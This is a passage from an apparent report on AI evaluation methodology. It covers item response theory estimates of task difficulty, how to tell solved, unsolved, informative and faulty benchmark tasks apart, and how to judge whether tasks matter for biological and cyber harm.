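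A task can look extremely hard partly because models' results on it barely track ability. When a task's discrimination is close to zero, its curve is almost flat, and the point where it crosses 50% can be far outside the range of the data. A tiny change in slope then moves the estimated difficulty by a large amount. Takayama and Shimizu show this effect in a subject-by-subject analysis of MMLU, with 6,544 model entries in total. In high-school mathematics, 121 of the 270 questions had a discrimination of zero, compared with 5 of the 193 in high-school government and politics. The mathematics questions with a discrimination above zero also had a high median difficulty, at 2.3.

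One remedy is to use the probabilities that some models output for each answer option, which carry more information than whether the answer was right or wrong. In the simulations, adding 50 models with these probabilities to 100 models with only right-or-wrong results improved the task estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models of the second kind. But some developers don't release these probabilities, and models that reason before they answer may not produce them in a usable form. The method also suits multiple-choice questions much better than long laboratory or coding exercises.

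Another remedy is to estimate fewer parameters at once. Land and Bikel first estimated the abilities using only tasks on which success broadly followed overall ability, with a single discrimination for each group of tasks. Then they held the abilities fixed and estimated each task separately, within limits that kept every difficulty between −2 and 2. Those limits were reasonable for their purpose of finding wrong answer keys, but would be a poor choice for studying the hardest tasks, because many of them could be assigned the maximum difficulty.

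For a small table of results from frontier models, a sensible first analysis would give every task the same discrimination, use moderate priors and report an uncertainty range for each task's difficulty. If leaving out a few models substantially changes the order of the tasks, broad bands such as "easy", "middling" and "hard" are safer than a precise ranking.

### Checking that one scale is enough

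All the formulas so far assume that each model has a single ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tests this assumption on the 134 models that had a valid score for every retained task. It estimates each model's ability on each of the eight benchmarks, then looks for fewer factors that could explain the differences between models. One factor explains 47% of the variance, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. The paper labels the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm".

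A single scale would have been misleading in this case. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests on two of the benchmarks tended to do badly on a third, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). Averaging these benchmarks would partly cancel the opposing results.

The exact number of abilities is less certain. The team also fitted versions with one to four abilities directly to the task-by-task results and checked how well each version predicted the results of models left out of the fitting. Adding a second ability improved the predictions a lot, adding a third helped less than half as much, and adding a fourth helped little. The version with two abilities had the best BIC. The researchers' firm conclusion is that there are at least two.

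Skills may fit a single scale better than safety behaviour does, since a stronger model is often better at many things. But the fit varies even within one benchmark. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis of MMLU, the main component accounted for 64% of the variance in high-school psychology and only 26% in abstract algebra. Hofmann and colleagues found that a separate scale for each of their six benchmarks worked better than one scale for all six.

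A biology benchmark might test whether models can recall virology, interpret DNA sequences and use software. Suppose a new model improves only at using software. With a single ability scale, its estimated ability would rise a little, and the predicted scores would rise slightly on every type of task, including virology, where the model had not improved. An analyst can check for this by comparing predicted and actual results for each type of task. If certain models consistently do better or worse than predicted on one type, that type needs its own scale.

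### Whole benchmarks on one scale

Where task-by-task results are missing, a cruder version of the same idea can use average scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fits this equation:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The equation has the same form as the two-parameter version, but the left-hand side is now an average score instead of the chance of solving one task. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. Scores rise sharply once models reach the level of the tasks if these are all about equally hard, but slowly if they range from trivial to nearly impossible.

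The dataset has 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Overlaps between the benchmarks each model was tested on make it possible to place them all on one scale. If one model was tested on an easy and a medium benchmark, and another on the same medium benchmark and a hard one, the medium benchmark links the easy and hard ones. To fix the scale, the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of commonsense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's estimated ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI uses a rescaled version of the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

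This method relies on average scores, so it can't test RAND's finding directly. Another drawback is that splitting one benchmark into two gives it about twice the influence, even though the questions are the same. A single scale again misses some specialisation. For example, several Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images.

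*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so most scores lie on the flat, lower part of the curve, where a large change in difficulty barely changes the predicted score. Noise in these scores can therefore raise the difficulty estimate much more than it lowers it. Suppose a hypothetical model with a capability of 2.5 has a true score of 2% on a new benchmark with a slope of 2, which implies a difficulty of about 4.4. If noise raises the measured score by two points to 4%, the estimate falls to 4.1, but if noise lowers the score by nearly as much, to 0.1%, the estimate rises to about 6. Near a score of 50%, a two-point error would shift the estimate by only 0.04.

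*Every Eval Ever* fits an item response theory (IRT) model with a single scale to task-level results from several datasets. It finds that the tasks in Wordle Arena, a word game, are generally harder and more varied in difficulty than those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Such comparisons are sound as long as some models solve the tasks. If every model fails a task, the results put a lower limit on its difficulty but no upper limit, and any exact estimate comes from the prior. Analysts sorting tasks by difficulty should therefore put all such tasks in one top band and leave them unranked until a model solves some of them.

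## Separating informative tasks from solved, unsolved and faulty ones

With a response matrix and estimates of difficulty, an analyst can sort the tasks into four groups. A task is solved if current frontier models nearly always get it right, and unsolved if none of them gets it right reliably. A task is informative if the stronger of these models do better on it than the weaker ones. A faulty task has a wrong answer key, a broken test or an ambiguous question, and its results can look like those of any other group. The analyst can use the group sizes to test the first part of RAND's finding, that many tasks no longer tell models apart, and can then see which tasks are still useful for measuring recent gains.

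A workable procedure is:

1. Choose the frontier models that the sort refers to, such as the strongest model from each leading developer, and record the date.
2. Pick out the tasks that every model fails and those on which weaker models do better than stronger ones. Have specialists inspect them, and remove the faulty ones.
3. Apply a rule for solved tasks to the rest.
4. Classify a task as unsolved if no frontier model solves it reliably over repeated runs.
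5. Check that success on each remaining task rises with ability. If it does, the task is informative. If it doesn't, leave the task out, because its results are mostly noise.
6. Repeat the sort with a different rule and report how many tasks change group.

### Rules for solved tasks

The simplest rule is a fixed pass rate. A task might count as solved if at least 80% of the models in the table get it right.

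Another rule uses only the strongest models' results. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), a study by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, counts a task as solved if the three most capable models from the previous six months all answer it correctly on their first attempt.

In this invented matrix, six models run from A, the weakest, to F, the strongest. A tick marks a success.

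| Task | A | B | C | D | E | F | 80% pass rate | Three strongest all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Solved | Solved |
| 2 | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Not solved | Solved |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | Solved | Not solved |
| 4 | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ | Not solved | Not solved |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | – | – | Not solved | Not solved |
| 6 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | Not solved | Not solved |

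The rules disagree on tasks 2 and 3. Task 2 helps to rank all six models, but it doesn't distinguish D, E and F from each other, so it counts as solved for a claim about the frontier. On task 3, the strongest model's only failure may be a slip, and ignoring it, as the pass-rate rule does, is probably right. Only the three weakest models succeed on task 6, which suggests a wrong answer key. Neither rule detects this problem, so the inspection comes first.

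A task's pass rate depends on which models are in the table. If we added one more weak model and it failed task 3, the pass rate would drop from 83% to 71% and the task would no longer count as solved, even though the frontier models' results had not changed.

The three-strongest rule avoids this problem but relies on very few results. If each of the three models solves a task 90% of the time, all three will succeed on one attempt each only 73% of the time, so the rule would miss more than a quarter of such tasks. If each model had only a 50% chance, the rule would still count the task as solved one time in eight. Repeated runs remove most of this error. For example, the analyst could require each model to succeed in at least nine out of ten runs.

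Whether a task counts as solved also depends on how many models must solve it. Across two half-year periods, the researchers sampled 159 coding tasks that the three strongest reference models had solved. Only 52 of these had been solved by every model in the comparison, older and newer. For science tasks, the corresponding figure was 140 of 200. Many tasks that no longer separate the best models therefore still separate weaker ones, so a report should state which models must solve a task for it to count as solved.

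A third approach removes tasks that are too easy, too hard or too noisy in one step, by requiring a minimum of information, *a*²P(1 − P), at the frontier's ability. Suppose the frontier's ability is 2 and the minimum is 0.2. A task with a discrimination of 1.5 passes if its difficulty is between about 0.5 and 3.5. A task with a discrimination below about 0.9 fails at any difficulty, because its peak information, *a*²/4, is less than 0.2.

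The rule depends on estimates of each task's discrimination, which are unreliable when the table has few models. Task 6 would have a negative discrimination, since success falls as ability rises, but the formula squares the discrimination, *a*, which removes the minus sign. Unless the software restricts discriminations to positive values, the rule could rank a task with a wrong answer key among the most informative.

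For a small table of frontier models, the three-strongest rule with repeated runs is the best main rule. The information rule is a useful check once there are enough models to estimate each task's discrimination well.

### Why the informative set moves

A task's difficulty can stay the same while its usefulness changes. This table shows the information from two tasks, both with a discrimination of 1.5, as the frontier's ability rises:

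| Task difficulty | Frontier at 1 | Frontier at 2 | Frontier at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

The easier task is nearly five times as informative as the harder one at first, but less than a tenth as informative by the end. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the same process in an economic model where a fixed benchmark loses value as the frontier moves past its tasks. They cite SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding on which models passed human performance within eighteen months of its release. In their model, a task also separates models less well the more developers or their models have been exposed to it.

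The analyst therefore has to sort the tasks again for each generation of models, but should also keep the old sort. If all the older models fail a task and all the newest ones solve it, a sort based on the newest models would put it in the solved group, and an analysis restricted to informative tasks would leave out one of the clearest gains. The analyst should group tasks by the older models' results when measuring gains between two generations, and by today's results when finding out what still separates today's models.

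Akhtar and colleagues studied how whole benchmarks lose their ability to separate models. They took most of their 60 benchmarks from 61 documents that major developers published between 2022 and 2025, keeping only benchmarks that appeared in at least five of the documents. They then compared each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties with the saturation index from the first section.

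Age and the number of tasks were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant on its own, but age did predict saturation in the analysis of all the properties together.

Larger benchmarks score as less saturated partly because adding tasks reduces the noise estimate used in the index. In the first section's example, raising the number of tasks from 400 to 6,400 while keeping the same top scores would lower the index from about 0.86 to about 0.54. More tasks make it easier to detect a real difference between models, but a lower index on larger benchmarks doesn't show that models take longer to master them.

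Neither keeping questions private nor asking for open-ended answers made a detectable difference to saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a benefit from privacy. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. This is mildly encouraging for biology tests, which specialists often write, but experts can still write faulty tasks.

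### Faults among the unsolved tasks

Faulty tasks make up a growing share of failures as models improve. Suppose 30 tasks in a 1,000-task benchmark have tests that reject correct answers. If an older model fails 300 tasks, including those 30, faulty tests cause a tenth of its failures. If a newer model fails only 60, including the same 30, faulty tests cause half of them, so it would be a serious mistake to treat all 60 tasks as beyond its ability.

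OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, released in February 2026, found this problem in practice. It covered 138 programming tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks with frequent failures for the audit.

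Errors can be common even in a benchmark written for experts. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Anyone who sorted the original problems by difficulty would need to sort them again.

A new success on a faulty task can also be misleading. If a programming test accepts only one of several correct solutions, a model that saw the official solution in training will pass more easily than one that works out its own. Akhtar and colleagues report OpenAI's finding that performance on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflects this kind of contamination. If the newest models suddenly pass tasks that specialists consider faulty, contamination is a more likely explanation than greater skill.

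Harder tasks are also harder to inspect. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, warn of a point where people can no longer tell whether a question is difficult or just ambiguous. In dual-use biology, inspectors may also need laboratory evidence to determine whether a protocol would work. If they can't decide whether a task is faulty or beyond the models' ability, it should stay in a separate group.

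Solved tasks also need some checking, because a lenient test can accept wrong answers. Inspecting a random sample is usually enough to show whether this problem is common.

### Finding wrong answer keys in the response matrix

Inspecting every task is expensive, so it helps to know where to look first. Land and Bikel developed a way to rank questions by how likely their answer key is to be wrong. They add a ceiling, *d*, to the formula with a guessing floor:

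P(success) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here "success" means that the model's answer matches the answer key, and the ceiling is the chance that an extremely able model's answer matches. The method fits the curve to each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1, so that the chance of a match rises with ability, and once with the ceiling fixed at 0, so that it falls. It flags the question if the falling curve fits better.

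Suppose ten models answer a question, and three of the five weakest match the answer key but none of the five strongest do. Among curves that never fall as models get stronger, the best fit is a flat line at 30%, with an average log-likelihood (a measure of fit) of about −0.61 per model. A curve that falls from 60% for the weaker five to zero for the stronger five fits clearly better, at about −0.34. The strong models probably agree on a better answer than the one in the key.

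Land and Bikel applied this method to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, using their 114 models. Of the 200 questions the method ranked most suspicious, 95% had a wrong answer key, excluding ambiguous questions. The method flagged 874 questions, and 81% of these had a wrong key or were ambiguous, compared with 3% of those it didn't flag.

These accuracy figures measure agreement with the verdicts of GPT-5.4, which read other models' arguments for and against each key. People checked only some of the flagged questions and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld a key when the question was ambiguous. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but the remaining models could still make the same mistakes.

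This method is particularly likely to raise false alarms on hard science questions. It flagged six of the 165 questions it analysed from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions validated by independent experts, and Land and Bikel treat these as false alarms. On such questions, weak models guess more or less at random, while stronger ones converge on a plausible wrong answer that the question's writer included as a trap. A wrong answer key would produce the same pattern in the response matrix, so specialists have to decide whether the key is correct.

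The method also needs many models. With 57 models, 97% of the top 100 flagged questions had wrong answer keys. This fell to 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven. The method can't assess a question that every model fails, because the models' results don't differ. Land and Bikel removed these questions before fitting and examined them by hand. There were only 27, but a new and very hard benchmark could have many more.

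The flagged questions can also help test for contamination. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model designed to score other models' answers, matched the apparently wrong keys on 78% of flagged questions, compared with 38% for similar models. The keys may have been in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Either way, its high score on these benchmarks is poor evidence of general ability.

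### What transcripts of solved tasks can add

After the tasks are sorted, a benchmark may have too few informative ones left to separate the newest models. One option is to study how models solve the easy tasks. Transcripts record a model's reasoning, messages and tool use, so they can show when two models reach the right answer in very different ways.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether these differences predict performance on harder tasks, using past models to recreate the problem. For each half-year, the researchers tried to predict the abilities of eight new models, with seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references. They used the three-strongest rule to split benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity into solved tasks and the rest. They measured each model's true ability on the harder tasks with item response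 theory, but based their predictions only on correct transcripts from solved tasks.

The best method was pairwise judging. A language model compares two correct transcripts for the same task and picks the one more likely to be from the more capable model. The researchers show it each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever comes first. They use comparisons between reference models of known ability to work out how the judge's choices relate to ability, then use its choices between new and reference models to place the new ones on the ability scale.

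Across 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 0.86 for simple features such as length, 1.01 for scoring each transcript separately, and 1.37 for the baseline. The typical error was about 0.5 units of ability for pairwise judging and 1.2 for the baseline.

The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes every new model has the average ability of the previous half-year's models, and new models are usually better than that. A baseline that added the typical half-yearly improvement would have been a harder test. The advantage over the baseline was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, where models take many steps and leave long records. In science, the error was 0.21, against 0.65 for the baseline, but it rose above the baseline's when the researchers used only tasks that every model had solved. These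 results are a reason for caution about biology tests made up of short questions.

In early 2025, the method failed badly in mathematics on the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The mean squared error was 6.20 for five of these models, compared with 0.24 for three new models of the older type. The judges, which were models from late 2024, placed the reasoning models between 2.1 and 3.0 units too low. Hiding the reasoning text from the judges cut the error to 3.37, which was still far too high. A safety team relying on these predictions would have underestimated the models that had improved most.

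Another limitation is that companies usually don't release their models' full reasoning, and hiding it made predictions three to four times worse in coding, cybersecurity and science. Even without the reasoning, pairwise judging beat the baseline for all six closed models that the researchers tested on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The judging is fairly cheap, at $55 to $105 for each half-year of models.

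Transcripts can therefore help rank new models when scores no longer do. They can't show whether recent gains are on hard, risk-relevant tasks, because they give a single ability estimate for each model.

### Adaptive testing

Adaptive testing makes better use of the informative tasks that already exist. The evaluator starts with a task of medium difficulty and estimates the model's ability from the result, then chooses the task that would provide the most information at that estimate. The evaluator updates the estimate after each result and repeats the process until the uncertainty is small enough. Hofmann and colleagues proposed a method for language models that works this way.

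Choosing tasks near a model's level can greatly reduce the number needed. With a discrimination of 1.5, reducing the standard error to 0.3 takes about 20 tasks at the model's level, or about 110 if they are all two units below it. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) cites earlier research in which 100 carefully selected questions reproduced the model rankings from the roughly 14,000 in MMLU.

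But adaptive testing can't help if the benchmark has no tasks near the frontier. It also produces a poor response matrix for testing RAND's finding. An older model would mostly receive medium-difficulty tasks and a newer one mostly hard tasks, so the two would have few tasks in common. The ability estimates could still be sound, but we couldn't compare the models task by task. And if the evaluator counts refusals as failures, the procedure will give a capable model that often refuses easier and easier tasks. Evaluators can use adaptive testing to place models on the scale, but they should run every potentially risk-relevant task on every model.

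### Writing harder tasks

New tasks are the most direct solution, but they take a lot of work to write. Patel and colleagues, at Meta, wrote a benchmark of 820 problems that combine several kinds of reasoning without requiring much specialist knowledge. Each problem took about 11 hours, including the reference answer, grading criteria and reviews, for a total of roughly 9,000 hours, or more than four years of work for one person.

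Each informative task takes more time than each task written, because some new tasks turn out to be too easy, too hard or faulty. If only one in five separated the frontier models, each informative task would take 55 hours. Dual-use biology tasks would probably require more resources, since their writers need rarer expertise and have to handle hazardous material securely.

Human baselines also take many hours of work. Patel and colleagues gave 246 people 20 problems each and five hours to solve them, a total of up to 1,230 hours for an average of six attempts per problem. The participants could use any tools, including AI models, so their scores don't show how well people do unaided. The team also considers the time limit, about 15 minutes per problem, too short for most participants to check and improve the AI's answers. A proper expert baseline on long laboratory problems would need far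 more time per attempt.

Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of making benchmarks will rise faster and faster as models improve, because very few people can write questions at the frontier. This is a plausible assumption in their model, not a measured trend. They also argue that private producers will invest too little, since much of the benefit from a good benchmark goes to others.

Partial credit can make each new task more informative. Patel and colleagues had experts divide 528 of their problems into separately graded criteria, typically six per problem. If no model fully solves a problem but one meets four criteria and another meets two, the problem still distinguishes between them. This works only if the criteria reflect real progress, which specialists have to judge when the task represents a step towards a weapon.

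Models could also write the questions. Marro and colleagues propose a method in which one model writes a question and an answer, and the other models look for specific errors in them. A successful challenge to either one eliminates the question. Otherwise, the other models try to answer it. A panel of models settles disputes over alleged errors, and people decide when the panel is split. They only need to judge whether a particular step is wrong, without understanding the whole solution. In a trial on mathematics with eight models, the scores were stable and correlated with other measures of ability.

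An answer that survives this process may still be wrong, since the critics may have missed the error. The method also depends on criticisms that someone can check quickly, such as a counterexample to a mathematical claim. A mistake in a biological protocol may show up only when someone tries it in a laboratory, so the method is much less suited to many of the tasks that matter most here.

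## Judging which tasks matter for real-world harm

The response matrix can show which tasks are hard and which still separate frontier models, but it can't show which ones matter for harm. People have to judge that from what each task requires and from an account of how harm occurs. Ellison and colleagues at RAND used an "interpretive taxonomy" alongside item response theory for their biology finding. Researchers have tried several other methods, which can lead to different judgments about the same task.

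A task's difficulty is a poor guide to whether it matters for real-world harm. Identifying the composer of an unsigned page of Renaissance music might be beyond every current model, but a model that could do it would be no more dangerous. Current models can easily write an email that passes for a message from an employee's manager, and attacks on companies often begin with such emails. That task is still relevant to risk, even though it can't contribute to recent gains because it is already solved.

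Each task needs separate labels for difficulty and relevance to real-world risk. If raters call tasks dangerous because they look hard, the labels will overlap. A finding that gains are concentrated on risk-relevant tasks would then only repeat the finding that gains are concentrated on hard ones.

### Starting from a path to harm

The most direct method is to describe how an attack would unfold, identify the steps that now stop most people who might try it, and check whether a task reflects one of those steps. Righetti (2025) does this in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI. The report considers a scenario in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, try to cause an epidemic.

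Righetti identifies three technical barriers to a biological attack. Attackers would need to know which pathogen could spread widely, have the practical laboratory skills to produce it, and obtain materials and plan the operation without being caught. A biology task is relevant to this scenario if success on it suggests that a model could help someone overcome one of these barriers.

The evidence is stronger for some barriers than for others. Righetti rates pathogen discovery and laboratory work as hard, but describes the agreement among sources as medium and the evidence as limited. He rates obtaining materials as moderately difficult, with high agreement and medium evidence. Difficulty is therefore least certain for the steps where an AI model's help might matter most.

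Many of the experts he interviewed also thought that no single barrier blocks all attempts. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. If two independent barriers each let through one attempt in ten, one attempt in a hundred gets past both. Removing either barrier makes success ten times as likely, and removing both makes it a hundred times as likely. Raters should therefore record which barrier each task concerns, because modest gains against several barriers could matter more than a large gain against one.

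There is more than one way to decide which steps are bottlenecks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite an earlier analysis of cyberattacks that counts a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources. They prefer to look at each step's chance of success, which they think may work across more types of risk. In this invented attack, the two rules disagree:

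| Step | Share of total cost | Chance of success | Largest possible increase in overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 80% | 90% | 1.1 times |
| Gaining entry | 5% | 20% | 5 times |
| Collecting the money | 15% | 80% | 1.25 times |

The cost rule selects preparation and collecting the money, while the success rule selects gaining entry, because perfect help with entry would make the whole attack five times as likely to succeed. Perfect help with preparation would raise the chance of success by only about 11%. Cheaper preparation could still increase harm by allowing more attempts, so an analyst should consider both cost and the chance of success.

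The weakness of starting from a path to harm is that the tasks that matter depend on the scenario. Help with basic laboratory skills could matter a great deal to an untrained person but not at all to a state weapons programme. Righetti's three barriers come from a scenario about poorly resourced attackers, and he says other threats need separate analysis.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues set out criteria for choosing scenarios. They describe each scenario by its actor, target and vector (the means of attack), using established classifications where these exist. They then select the most relevant combinations, which together must represent enough of the overall risk to support a decision about releasing a model. A task that doesn't matter in any of the chosen scenarios may still matter in one they left out.

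### Classing tasks by the knowledge they need

Another method is to sort tasks by the knowledge or abilities they require. Some require textbook facts, some require practical know-how that specialists rarely write down, and some require the model to use tools and carry out work itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides biology evaluations similarly, into those that test general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous knowledge needed for a particular step towards a weapon, and the ability to automate a step.

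These classes help judge relevance because a model adds little by repeating facts that anyone could find. It removes a bigger obstacle when it supplies know-how that only a few specialists have.

Epoch AI used this reasoning in June 2025 to compare three benchmarks that developers often use. It judged the VCT substantially more informative about biological risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP. The VCT asks models to troubleshoot virology experiments, often from both text and images. Many of its questions depend on tacit knowledge, which people find hard to put into words and usually learn through practice.

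LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model could be a useful assistant in biology research. It covers general skills such as reading figures and working with DNA sequences, and FutureHouse did not design it to measure dangerous ones. One part, ProtocolQA, tests whether the model can find artificial errors added to published laboratory protocols. Epoch AI doubts that these errors resemble real ones, and points out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

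WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Epoch AI found that many of them resembled a science quiz more than real work. Epoch suggests this may be because the makers designed WMDP for research on making models "unlearn" hazardous information, rather than to measure practical laboratory knowledge.

The ranking is persuasive for whole benchmarks, but it doesn't show how relevant each task is. A VCT question could depend on a routine detail, and a LAB-Bench question could happen to test a scarce skill. Raters also need to consider the path to harm to judge which scarce knowledge matters. Good bakers, for example, have a lot of tacit knowledge that doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

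Written questions also generally can't test for some of the main obstacles, such as acquiring manual skill by doing experiments and getting access to a suitable laboratory. Epoch AI thinks sceptics may overstate the importance of manual skill, since virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles. It also argues that low scores are more informative than high ones, because a model that fails these tests probably adds little risk, while a model that passes may or may not add much.

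### Asking experts to rate severity

Experts can also rate each task directly. For DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions, experts assessed how severe the dual-use concern was in each question. The questions are realistic, and they are ambiguous because the same process could produce something useful or something harmful. Scale AI developed the benchmark with a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Experts assembled the questions and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

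Expert severity ratings give every task a label that an analyst can compare directly with the gains, but "severity" can combine several judgements. For example, if a question is about a chemical accident that killed thousands of people and its answer is in every encyclopedia, one expert may rate it as severe because of the deaths, while another may rate it low because the answer would help nobody cause such an accident. Using separate scales for the size of the possible harm and for how much the answer would help someone cause it would make this disagreement visible.

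FedScoop does not report what rating scale DualChem's experts used, how many experts rated each question, or how often they agreed. These details would determine how reliable the ratings are for testing whether AI gains are concentrated on dangerous tasks.

Scale's results suggest that AI models should not replace experts as raters, even though they would be cheaper, because the models' severity ratings differed significantly from the experts'. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, also expected models to refuse more often when they rated a question as high-risk and low-benefit, but found no such relationship, so refusals are a poor substitute for severity ratings too.

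*SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark covering 12 scientific disciplines, automatically scores how harmful a model's answer is, and reports closer agreement with expert annotations than other automated methods achieved. But these scores don't measure how relevant a task is to real-world harm, since the answer to a highly relevant task may be harmless if the model refuses or gets it wrong. Rating tasks by the answers they receive would also make the ratings depend on the models' results, and the analyst needs to keep the two separate.

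### Rating what a task demands

ADeLe, short for Annotated Demand Levels, uses a set of scales to rate how much a task requires of a model in areas such as verbal comprehension, attention and subject knowledge. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) wrote a rubric for each scale, had the language model GPT-4o apply the rubrics, and measured how well its ratings agreed with people's. *ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, describes a collection of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, rated on 18 scales.

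The method produces a profile of each task's demands and describes models' abilities on the same scales, so an analyst can compare the two to predict how a model will do on a new task. The ratings come from the text of the task, so adding models to the table doesn't change them, though it can change IRT difficulties.

These profiles can show why a task is hard. For example, one difficult biology question may need specialist knowledge, while another needs only basic knowledge but comes with a 200-page document. If new models improve only on the second, they may have become better at handling long texts without learning any more biology. Zhou and colleagues found that benchmarks often include such unintended demands.

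A demand profile still doesn't show whether a task is dangerous, since a question about orchid breeding and one about a dangerous virus could have identical profiles. Zhou and colleagues describe their paper as "purely focused on capabilities" and leave scales for safety to future work. For now, demand ratings are best used to check whether a task that looks relevant to real-world harm tests the skill that would make it relevant.

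### Linking tasks to a risk model

The most ambitious method measures a task's relevance by how much a model's success on it should change the estimated chance of harm. This needs a risk model, which multiplies the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage a success would cause.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues of the non-profit SaferAI build such a model in six steps. They choose scenarios, break each into measurable parts, and estimate the risk without AI. Next they choose indicators, such as benchmark results, that could justify changing an estimate, and ask experts how large the change should be. Finally, they run many simulations with values drawn from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible risks. Under this approach, a task is relevant only if its result would change an estimate in the model.

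Much of the same team had asked experts to make these estimates in an earlier pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). In the study's scenario, criminals trick their way into a large company's computer systems, install malware, and then steal data or money or demand a ransom. The experts estimated the chance that the group would succeed at one step, creating and deploying the malware, assuming that the earlier steps had worked and that the group could use the model freely.

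The team took five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity exercises. They looked for tasks that involved attack more than defence, had some connection to malware, and ranged widely in difficulty. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve them. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest one the model could solve. They started from a 25% chance without AI, an estimate by professional forecasters in another study.

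The workshop lasted two hours and followed the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make a first estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise their estimate. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to produce a consensus. Nine of the 20 invited experts took part. The team excluded two who had misunderstood the question, and two others left halfway through, leaving only five sets of estimates for the last three tasks.

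The experts worked in two groups. These are the averages of their revised estimates, calculated from the individual answers that the paper publishes:

| Fastest human team's time on the hardest task solved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Across both groups, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues conclude that models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, would raise the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve nearly all of Cybench would raise that chance to between 40% and 65%.

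The groups disagreed sharply about the hardest task. Group A estimated that a model that could solve it would raise the criminals' chance of success by 47 percentage points, while Group B estimated 13. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so they would benefit greatly from a model that could solve complex problems. Group B replied that the exercises are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few people know how to use a model effectively for such work.

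Both groups had the same information about the tasks but disagreed about whether the tasks resembled the real work. More results on similar tasks would not resolve that disagreement. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues recommend tests that are closer to the real work, including studies of people working with a model's help.

In their individual answers, the experts also distinguished difficulty from relevance. Three experts in Group A rated both the 42-minute and the 123-minute task, and their average rating fell from 42% to 39% on the harder one. One of them considered the harder task more tedious but less creative, and less useful for making malware.

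Discussion had mixed effects. One expert lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30% after the group talked. But on the 244-minute task, discussion widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 to 25 points. The two remaining members of Group B gave identical revised estimates on each of the last three tasks, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because they had discussed their answers with each other.

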